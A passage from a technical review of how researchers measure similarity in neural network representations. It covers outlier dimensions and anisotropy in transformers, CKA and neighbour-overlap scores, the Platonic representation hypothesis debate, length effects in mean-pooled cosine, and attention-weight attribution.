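| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the expected cosine similarity. Deleting one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT reduced the r² between the original and new cosine similarities to 0.046, so the other 767 coordinates had almost no effect on which tokens counted as similar. In Word2Vec and GloVe, deleting a coordinate hardly changed the similarities.

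### A higher average or a different ranking

Suppose that one coordinate has the same value c for every token, and that the token's other coordinates form a vector of length s. If θ is the angle between two of these shorter vectors, the cosine of the full activations is

(c² + s² cos θ) / (c² + s²).

With c² = 99 and s² = 1, the cosine similarity is 0.99 + 0.01 cos θ, so every pair scores at least 0.98. A constant coordinate therefore raises the average cosine and shrinks the differences between pairs, but it doesn't change their ranking.

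If the coordinate is instead c for half of the tokens and −c for the other half, the first term is +c² when two tokens' signs agree and −c² when they differ. The average cosine is then about 0, as it would be for isotropic vectors, but every pair's cosine is close to either 0.98 or −0.98, and the ranking depends almost entirely on the sign of that one coordinate.

Real outlier dimensions fall between these extremes. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the top coordinate contributes over a quarter of the average cosine, but deleting it leaves r² at 0.967, so it behaves almost like a constant. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were always 180, nearly every cosine would be about 0.99. The measured average is 0.884, so the coordinate must vary a lot, which fits the r² of 0.028.

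A coordinate with a large mean can distort cosine similarity even if it varies only modestly. If its values for two tokens are m + a and m + b, their product is m² + m(a + b) + ab, so the mean m multiplies the deviations. Euclidean distance doesn't have this problem because the mean cancels in the subtraction. When one coordinate was deleted in layer 6 of BERT, the r² between scores before and after was 0.343 for cosine similarity but 0.988 for distance. Distance is still sensitive to coordinates with high variance, however. In layer 9 of GPT-2, deleting the three most variable coordinates reduced its r² to 0.002.

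The same arithmetic undermines the finding about self-similarity. A cosine can't exceed 1, so if the average cosine between random words is 0.99, subtracting it leaves at most 0.01, even for a word with identical activations in every sentence. The average in GPT-2's last layer is so high that the adjusted self-similarity had to be close to zero, regardless of how much context changes a word's activations.

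Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses after deleting five coordinates in each layer. The average cosine similarity between random tokens was then at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers. Representations of the same word in different contexts were also clearly more similar to each other than to representations of random words in every layer, including the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

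### Do the dominant coordinates matter to the model?

Plain cosine similarity might still be the right measure if the model also relied on the few coordinates that dominate it. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers. They used the KL divergence, averaged over 10,000 predictions, to measure how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Outlier coordinates often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

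This is compatible with the loss of accuracy in Pythia-12B described in the previous section, because that experiment zeroed 36 coordinates at once. Several coordinates can matter together even if the model can do without any one of them.

The dominant coordinates mostly reflected position and punctuation, especially whether a token came first in the text or was a full stop. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Researchers who used cosine similarity to study meaning were therefore partly measuring token position.

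If these coordinates hide information about meaning, correcting for them should bring the similarities closer to human judgements. Timkey and van Schijndel used 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, and averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardization improved agreement with the ratings in nearly every layer, except early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions still had very high variance. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the activation helped everywhere, though often less than standardization.

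After standardization, late layers agreed with the ratings about as well as middle layers did. Earlier studies had found that agreement fell sharply towards the end of the network and inferred that late layers lose general information about words. At least part of that decline came from the similarity measure. But the test covers only general word meaning, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes what is specific to each context. Standardization also has drawbacks, which are described in a later section.

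### Offset and spread are different things

Average cosine similarity measures only how far the activations' directions lean to one side. If x̂ and ŷ are the directions of two independently chosen tokens, then

average of x̂ · ŷ = ‖average of x̂‖².

A small ball of activations far from the origin has an average cosine similarity of nearly 1, even though the activations vary equally in every direction around their centre. Centring the ball on the origin lowers the average to about 0 without changing the ball's shape. The average is also 0 for a line of activations centred on the origin, although they vary in only one direction.

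Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *IsoScore*, argue that isotropy should mean equal variance in every direction, regardless of the mean. Their score starts from the principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that each captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the d components, their procedure simplifies to

k = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

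IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1).

Here k is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. If they vary equally along ten components and not at all along the others, k is 10. The score is 0 when the activations lie along a line and 1 when they form a round ball.

Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Every layer scored below 0.18, which means fewer than 140 effective directions out of 768. The scores did not fall noticeably with depth, although later layers had appeared less isotropic when measured by average cosine. By this measure the activations are very unevenly spread, but they need not form a narrow cone, since they can vary along few directions and still surround the origin.

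Rudman and colleagues also found much lower average cosines than earlier studies. They attribute the difference to sampling noise, because some of those studies used only about 1,000 pairs, but noise is unlikely to explain it. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of the average for 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel used 500,000 pairs and still found an average of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2, so something else in the set-ups must differ.

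### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

The early explanation for anisotropy was rare words. Training raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the others. A rare token is almost never correct, so training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction, and they end up pointing the same way.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy in models where the rare-word explanation should not apply. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary, but they still had high average cosines in at least some layers. In three families of speech transformers, every layer averaged 0.2 or more. By contrast, most convolutional image networks were close to isotropic. Two exceptions to this pattern were the image transformer MiT, which was isotropic,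 and the convolutional network ResNet-50, which was not.

Godey and colleagues then examined attention. In an untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. Adding the same vector to every input made the block concentrate its attention on fewer tokens. Over the course of a BERT model's training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Either drift makes the dot products between queries and keys larger in magnitude, which lets a head attend more selectively. They suggest that training favours selective attention and that anisotropy follows from it. The evidence from training covers only one language model, and in the published abstract they say only that anisotropy "might actually be inherent" to transformers.

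A layer's average cosine always equals the squared length of its mean direction (the average of its activations after each is scaled to length one), so anisotropy measured this way always involves some shared drift in direction. One of their tests therefore supports less than it seems to. In some models, a layer's average cosine did not correlate significantly with the length of its mean activation, which they take as a sign that a shared drift does not account for the anisotropy. But the correlation can fail simply because norms change from layer to layer.

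Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic activations. They trace this to the final LayerNorm, which training adjusts in favour of isotropy. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, also found low cosine similarities in the last layer of small models they trained themselves. Transformers can therefore produce isotropic output. This does not refute an explanation of anisotropy based on attention, since a final normalization layer can remove an offset present in earlier layers.

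*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) returns to word frequency as a possible cause of anisotropy. It follows token embeddings through the training of several models. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. The correlation was much weaker in one EuroBERT model and slightly positive in another. The main directions in which activations vary also received a larger share of the training gradient than an equal number of perpendicular directions, so training may keep reinforcing directions that are already strong. Attention, word frequency and the optimizer could all contribute to anisotropy, but none of these studies measures their relative importance.

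### How many directions do newer models use?

Measurements on newer models vary even more than the dispute over whether anisotropy is inherent would suggest. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many principal components it takes to capture a given proportion of a layer's variance.

| Model | Coordinates | Components for 50%, middle layer | Components for 90%, middle layer | Components for 90%, last layer |
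|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

The answer can depend heavily on the layer. In Pythia-6.9B's middle layer, one component captures at least 90% of the variance, so the activations lie almost on a line. Reaching 90% in the last layer takes 1,925 components, because the activations there are spread over many directions.

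Li and Subramani found that the collapse to a single component coincides with extreme coordinates. The largest values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. A few tokens with values that large can determine the result. Suppose that 1% of the sampled activations have 8,000 in one coordinate and the rest have 0 there. The variance of that coordinate is then about 630,000. If each of the other 1,535 coordinates had a standard deviation of 5, that coordinate would hold 94% of the total variance.

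A count of one may therefore mostly reflect a handful of tokens with massive activations. This could also help explain the difference between Qwen and Llama. By default, Llama puts a start marker before the text, and the massive activation falls on that marker. Li and Subramani sampled activations at words, so their sample may have excluded it. Repeating the count without first tokens would test this.

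The share of variance a component explains is also a poor guide to the share of information it carries. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 96 to 97% accuracy. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached 97% at the same relative depth, although that model's variance is spread over thousands of components.

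### Which of the 2019 claims survive?

The high average cosines are real, but language model activations do not generally lie in a narrow cone. In the models from 2019, a few coordinates produced most of the effect. The claim that a word's vectors in different contexts hardly resemble each other in GPT-2's last layer does not hold, because removing five coordinates reverses the result.

A weaker version of the claim that upper layers are more specific to context still holds, and it is supported by a method that does not use cosine similarity. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Between the first and last layers, accuracy fell from 84% to 53% in GPT-2 small and from 86% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. A word's identity is therefore harder to read from later layers, but much of it remains.

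The claim that a fixed vector accounts for less than 5% of a word's variance rests on percentages that do not match their definition. Ethayarajh defined this proportion as the largest squared singular value of the word's activations divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, which is the share that a single direction through the origin can capture. For vectors of equal length, this share is at least their average cosine similarity, because the direction of their mean captures that much. ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the share there should be 100%. Yet Ethayarajh reports averages below 5% for every layer of ELMo and BERT, even before subtracting a baseline. The mismatch may have arisen because the calculation removed the mean at some point. The mean is the natural choice for a fixed vector, so the figure is weak evidence against using one.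 In Ethayarajh's own tests, fixed vectors from the first layer of BERT beat GloVe on seven of nine word benchmarks.

The proposal to penalize anisotropy is based on the idea that uneven geometry makes models worse. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this idea on 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of training data. They focused on the effective rank of the output matrix, which is high when the matrix uses many directions about equally. Models with a higher effective rank usually predicted text better, but there were many exceptions. Larger batches reliably raised the effective rank, but predictions improved only up to a certain batch size and then got worse.

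Kulkarni and colleagues also examined a case that earlier researchers had cited as evidence of harm. Pythia-14M gets worse late in training, just as the effective rank of its output matrix drops sharply. They trained a near copy with a different arrangement of attention and MLP blocks, and neither problem appeared. When they trained the copy with smaller batches and less data, its effective rank did become very low, but its predictions still did not get worse during training. The geometry of the last layer's activations varied less between models and also did not explain the differences in performance. Low effective rank can therefore accompany a training failure without causing it, and making a model more isotropic is not a dependable way to improve it.

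## Do layers, networks and languages represent things alike?

Researchers also compare whole layers and networks. They may want to know whether neighbouring layers do much the same work, or whether a language model and an image model represent the world in similar ways. Cosine similarity cannot answer these questions directly, because two networks may differ in width (the number of coordinates in an activation), and even when the widths match, coordinate 12 of one network does not correspond to coordinate 12 of the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare how the activations are arranged relative to one another within each network.

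### Two scores and what they ignore

The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose. Suppose that n inputs produce the activations x₁, …, xₙ in one layer and y₁, …, yₙ in another. After centring both sets, one takes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each layer. This gives two tables with n rows and n columns:

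Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ

Linear CKA, the standard version, reads each table as one long list of n² numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²))

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change CKA, because their dot products stay the same. The division removes the effect of overall scale, and the centring removes the effect of adding the same vector to every activation.

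Stretching a single direction changes the CKA score, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear map generally gives every pair of layers the same value once a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights share their high-variance directions, which suggests that variance carries meaning. In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of such networks where earlier scores failed. However, directions with little variance hardly affect the score, even if they carry information that the network uses.

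Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a simpler measure. For each input, one lists the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network, then calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share three inputs, that input scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all inputs. Unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

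This score doesn't depend on how close the neighbours are or how the more distant inputs are arranged. If one network's distances are the squares of the other's, every input has the same neighbours in both, so the overlap is 1, but CKA can be lower. Activation length affects the overlap when neighbours are chosen by Euclidean distance, but not when they are chosen by cosine similarity.

### Why did blocks of layers look identical?

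Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used CKA to compare every pair of layers in ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks. In very wide or very deep ResNets, long runs of consecutive layers had highly similar activations, a pattern the researchers called block structure. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it seems to depend on a network's size relative to its training data.

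In the layers of a block, the first principal component explained a large share of the variance. When the researchers removed that component from the activations, the block almost vanished. The reason is visible when CKA is written in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the first layer, and let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. With λ′ⱼ and u′ⱼ for the second layer,

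CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√(Σ λᵢ²) √(Σ λ′ⱼ²)).

The denominator of CKA uses squared variances, which gives large ones much more weight. Suppose that two layers share one component with half of each layer's variance, and that the other half is spread evenly over 100 components that are unrelated between the layers. The shared component contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to each layer's sum of squares, and the other 100 contribute 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025. CKA is then 0.25 / 0.2525, or 0.99, although half of the variance is unrelated.

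A few long activations are enough to create such a component. The dot product of an activation with itself is its squared norm, and CKA then squares each entry in the table, so an input's influence can grow with the fourth power of its norm. If one activation is ten times longer than another after centring, its entry counts 10,000 times as much.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), by the same three researchers, found that this happened in the ResNets. They measured where each test image fell along the first component of a layer in the block. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median and produced much longer activations than the rest. These few images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights.

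Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these images caused the block by leaving them out of the comparison for three training runs of a 164-layer ResNet. Removing the 10% of images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three runs, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The networks were unchanged, so the block in the CKA results came from how the layers treated a small group of images.

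They also filled whole images with a single colour taken from one pixel of a dominant image. The network that reacted strongly to blue backgrounds produced even longer activations for plain blue images, but not for plain white ones. The network that reacted to white backgrounds did the reverse. Dominant images therefore raised the similarity of layers within a network and could lower it between networks, which explains the odd earlier result that blocks looked alike within a network but very different between two training runs.

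Scaling activations to equal length would not have fully solved the problem. The dominant images' activations are long and also point in similar directions, and Nguyen and colleagues still saw blocks, though weaker ones, when they replaced the dot product with cosine similarity.

The layers in a block may still be partly redundant. In their first study, the researchers could delete some of these layers with little loss of accuracy. This is better evidence of redundancy than a high CKA because it measures the effect on the network's output. They also trained networks with a penalty on any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance. The block disappeared and accuracy did not fall, so the dominant component was not necessary for good performance.

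These were image networks trained on small datasets, but language models also have dominant inputs. The vector for a token with a massive activation can be hundreds of times longer than those of neighbouring tokens, so a CKA score computed over tokens can depend almost entirely on the first token.

### Are networks converging on one picture of the world?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a much broader similarity, in which networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In their view, images and texts are like shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should end up with the same structure.

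Their main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10. Because they did not know which layers would correspond, they compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. They took some precautions against the problems described in earlier sections by averaging each caption's activations over its tokens, scaling the vectors to length 1 and cutting off extreme coordinates.

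Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, however, and they left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They had tried CKA first but found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA is too strict, since the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

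### How much similarity arises by chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on such comparisons even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width. Take two unrelated sets of activations whose coordinates all have variance 1. In a sample of n inputs, a coordinate from one set and a coordinate from the other will have a small covariance by accident, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA adds up these squares over all pairs of coordinates. For widths d and d′, the sum is on average

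d d′ / (n − 1),

apart from a factor that cancels in the division. Squares cannot be negative, so the accidents accumulate. After the division, CKA has a chance level of order d/n when the widths are equal and small relative to n. If the activations are normally distributed and vary equally in all directions, dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower.

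Extra width also inflates the score of networks that do have something in common. In a very wide space, independent random activations are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so every input is about equally unlike every other in both networks, and the two tables of dot products look the same. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in a simple model with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

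The other cause is the search for the best pair of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers have 1,024. Trying more pairs tends to raise the best score found by chance. For M pairs, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a multiple of √(log M). This bound grows by only 18% between 144 and 1,024 pairs, but deeper networks are often wider too, so the two effects add up.

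Their correction is to measure the chance level by shuffling. They keep the images in order and reassign the captions at random, using the same new order for every layer. They then recompute the scores for all layer pairs and record the highest. After repeating this several hundred times, they take as a threshold τ the value that about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed. A real maximum of s becomes

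(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. An identical pair of networks still scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study, using the same kind of image and caption data. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
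|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects each pair for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (fit after the best rotation, on fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global measures, which use all distances, became much weaker or vanished, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

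Every pair was still significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so vision and language models do share some global structure. However, the increase in global similarity with capability mostly disappeared. Huh and colleagues had based the Platonic hypothesis mainly on shared neighbours, which passed the test.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. The evidence for this is weaker. They used a version of CKA that counts only very short distances, and found no similarity above chance at the narrowest setting. But the raw scores there were close to 1, probably because almost every input counted as similar only to itself, which left few distances to compare. At the next wider setting, similarity was above chance again.

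### Did the correction remove too much?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can itself destroy a trend, because the highest real score and the highest shuffled score may come from different layers. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, which gives a corrected score of 0.29. A larger model reaches 0.55, but another of its layers varies along many directions and raises the threshold to 0.45. The larger model's corrected score is then 0.18, even if its best-matching layer has a low chance level of its own.

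Something like this seems to happen in practice. In the first generation of LLaMA models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi, Han and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either middle or final, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The second row of the table above fits their explanation, because a CKA already corrected for width kept a correlation of 0.65 until Gröger and colleagues calibrated the maximum over layers.

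Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the shared neighbours. Among only 1,024 captions, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. They repeated the comparison for one vision model and one language model with up to 15 million candidates. When they compared the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when k was kept at 1% of the candidates. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this decline.

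An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for so many candidates, so the agreement is real, but it is coarse. Both models place cars near cars, but one then groups them by pose and the other by make. Koepke and colleagues argue that comparing ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs also measures coarse categories, and that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is therefore not very local. They also found that agreement rises with language ability but levels off in recent models.

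Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to the change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie much closer to the input. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' interpretation. Both imply that an overlap score means little without the numbers of neighbours and candidates.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also looks for global structure, by comparing minimum spanning trees, which connect all inputs with the smallest total length of links. It uses the same shuffling correction and, as Shi, Han and colleagues summarize it, reports convergence in these trees. But every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The trees therefore add little to the evidence from neighbours.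 So far, the evidence supports agreement on broad categories, and this agreement increased with capability in the models of the original study, but the evidence does not establish convergence on a single detailed representation.

### Why do averages of long texts look alike?

Some researchers have argued that multilingual models work internally in something close to English, and that models trained on code represent other programming languages in a form close to Python. To compare two texts, researchers often average each text's token activations (mean pooling) and take the cosine of the two averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026) argue in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that this measure depends on how many tokens the texts contain.

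Their derivation treats each activation as a shared mean μ plus random noise. The noise is independent between tokens and has standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. Averaging m tokens leaves μ as it is but divides the variance of the noise by m, so the squared norm of the average is about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise left in one average is nearly perpendicular to μ and to the noise in the other. The dot product of the two averages is therefore about ‖μ‖². For texts with m and n tokens, this gives

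cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / √((‖μ‖² + σ²d/m) (‖μ‖² + σ²d/n)).

Both factors in the denominator shrink as the texts get longer, so the cosine rises. If the mean has norm 10 and the noise is 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, two texts of 100 tokens have a cosine of 100 / (100 + 40.96), or 0.71. If the second text has 333 tokens instead, its noise term falls from 40.96 to 12.3 and the cosine rises to 0.79. This calculation does not include the texts' content. Mitra and Kumar confirmed the effect with random vectors.

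The formula is an idealization because tokens in a real text share a topic, and the part of their activations that reflects it does not average away. Massive activations could even reverse the effect and make short texts look more alike than long ones. If the first token has a norm of 2,900 and the others have norms of about 13, the first token dominates the average, especially in short texts.

### Is Python's central role an artefact?

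Mitra and Kumar tested four code models on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined a language's Python proximity as its similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages. They then predicted it from the length ratio, the lowest token count divided by the highest. The ratio alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation between problems. Two other predictors, the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens the programs had in common, explained almost no additional variation.

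Mitra and Kumar repeated the analysis for CodeLlama-7B with CKA. The explained variation fell from 72% to 13%, and the standardized coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English and French sentences and 33% between English and German ones, but less than 1% with CKA. They conclude that languages do share representations, but that the special role of Python and English came from the similarity measure.

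The evidence that similarity depends on length is convincing, but the paper gets the direction of the effect on Python wrong. It argues that Python seems close to the other languages because its programs have the fewest tokens. By the paper's own formula, however, shorter texts have lower cosines. With the numbers used above, two programs of 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.71, while a Python program of 60 tokens has a cosine of only 0.65 with either of them. Python's shorter programs therefore lower its similarity to the other languages, and correcting for length should make it look more central. The positive coefficient fits this reading, since it means that Python was closest to the other languages on problems where the programs had similar lengths.

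The R² values do not show whether Python is an outlier either. They measure how much of the variation between problems length explains, and Python could be the closest language on average whether that share is large or small. The change of sign does not show it either, because Python could have a negative coefficient without being an outlier. Testing this would require comparing Python's average similarity to the other languages with their average similarity to each other. Mitra and Kumar list the average CKA between Python and the other languages, but not the average among those languages.

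They also get anisotropy backwards. They measure it by the ratio ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖², but in their model two random tokens have an average cosine of about 1/(1 + ρ), so ρ falls as anisotropy rises. In the simulation ρ is about 41 and the average cosine is 0.02, which is close to isotropic. If the average cosine were 0.5, lengthening the second text from 100 to 333 tokens would raise the similarity only from 0.990 to 0.994. The effect of length is largest at intermediate levels of anisotropy and vanishes at both extremes.

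Length had almost no effect on mean-pooled similarity in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Mitra and Kumar attribute this to low anisotropy and a small ρ, but in their model low anisotropy means a large ρ, which undermines their explanation.

### Can CKA serve as the corrected measure?

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to respond to most linear maps, so Mitra and Kumar are mistaken when they state that invertible linear maps leave it unchanged. They also mistakenly describe adding μ to all activations as an invertible linear map. Adding a constant vector is a shift, which is not linear. CKA ignores shifts only because of centring, which the formula that Mitra and Kumar print leaves out. Later they write that CKA does respond to shifts, which would make it unsuitable for removing μ.

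They also report the RV coefficient, an older statistic, which gives a length coefficient of +0.51, whereas CKA gives −0.37. Kornblith and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues both note that RV and linear CKA are the same quantity, so the two calculations must have differed in some other respect, such as centring or the choice of tokens. That difference, rather than the replacement of cosine with CKA, may explain the change of sign.

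The CKA values look suspiciously high. In Mistral-7B, the average is 0.9997 both for English with French and for English with German. For Python with the other languages, it is 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B but only 0.65 in the smaller CodeLlama-7B. Mitra and Kumar take the high values as proof that the languages' representations converge, but they did not test either of two simpler explanations.

One is the small number of tokens. CKA needs matched rows, so they used only tokens spelled the same in both texts, and they accepted sentence pairs with as few as three such tokens. With three tokens and a few thousand dimensions, the chance level described above is close to 1. Even with 20 tokens and activations that vary evenly along only 500 directions, it would be about 0.96.

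High-norm tokens can also inflate the measured similarity between languages. Start markers and full stops are written the same way in English, French and German, and in many models they have massive activations. Suppose that two sentences have 20 matched tokens, and that one token has a norm of 1,000 in both sentences while the rest have norms of 10. After centring, a single component that separates the high-norm token from the others accounts for more than 99% of the variance in each sentence. CKA then exceeds 0.999 even if the representations of the other 19 tokens have nothing in common. Images with blue backgrounds produce the block structure in the same way.

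The two explanations need different checks. Shuffling the tokens would reveal a high chance level but not a dominant token, because most shuffles would pair the long token with a short one. The score would then drop sharply, and the original match would look highly significant. Ruling out a dominant token requires removing the longest activations and computing CKA again, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their images.

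### Did the pivot claims depend on cosine?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024), the best-known study behind the claim that language models work in English, relied mainly on the logit lens. This conflicts with Mitra and Kumar's description of mean-pooled cosine as the main evidence for the claim. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the output matrix to show which words score highest. Wendler and colleagues applied it where Llama 2 was about to produce a word in another language. In the middle layers, the English equivalent often scored higher than the word the model went on to write. The length effect cannot explain this result, because the logit lens does not average over tokens. Mitra and Kumar themselves mention that a later study of the same question used the logit lens and probes as well.

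Their criticism bears more directly on the claim about Python, because they say they took their definition of Python proximity from a study that makes that claim. Whether Python has a special role in code models remains open. A fair test would compare all pairs of programming languages at matched lengths, after centring the vectors and excluding the few tokens with extreme norms.

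## Do attention weights and attribution scores show what drives an output?

Similarity scores compare activations but don't measure their effect on the model's output. Attribution methods divide an output among the parts that produced it, such as input tokens, attention heads or neurons. In transformers, the quickest method is to read the attention weights. Each weight multiplies a vector, so the size of the result depends on the vector's length as much as on the weight. Many researchers have nevertheless taken a high weight alone as a sign that a token matters.

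### Weight times length

For token i, an attention head computes a weighted sum of transformed vectors:

αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + …, with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O.

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and xⱼ is token j's activation as the head receives it. The matrix W_V turns this activation into a value vector with fewer coordinates, b_V is a constant shift, and W_O converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. Token j's contribution therefore has length αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of norm 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a norm of 2 contributes one of length 0.4, five times as long.

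Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs with a separator token after each paragraph. In an average head, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ was 22% of its mean. The spread was much larger in one head of the second layer, where the length ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

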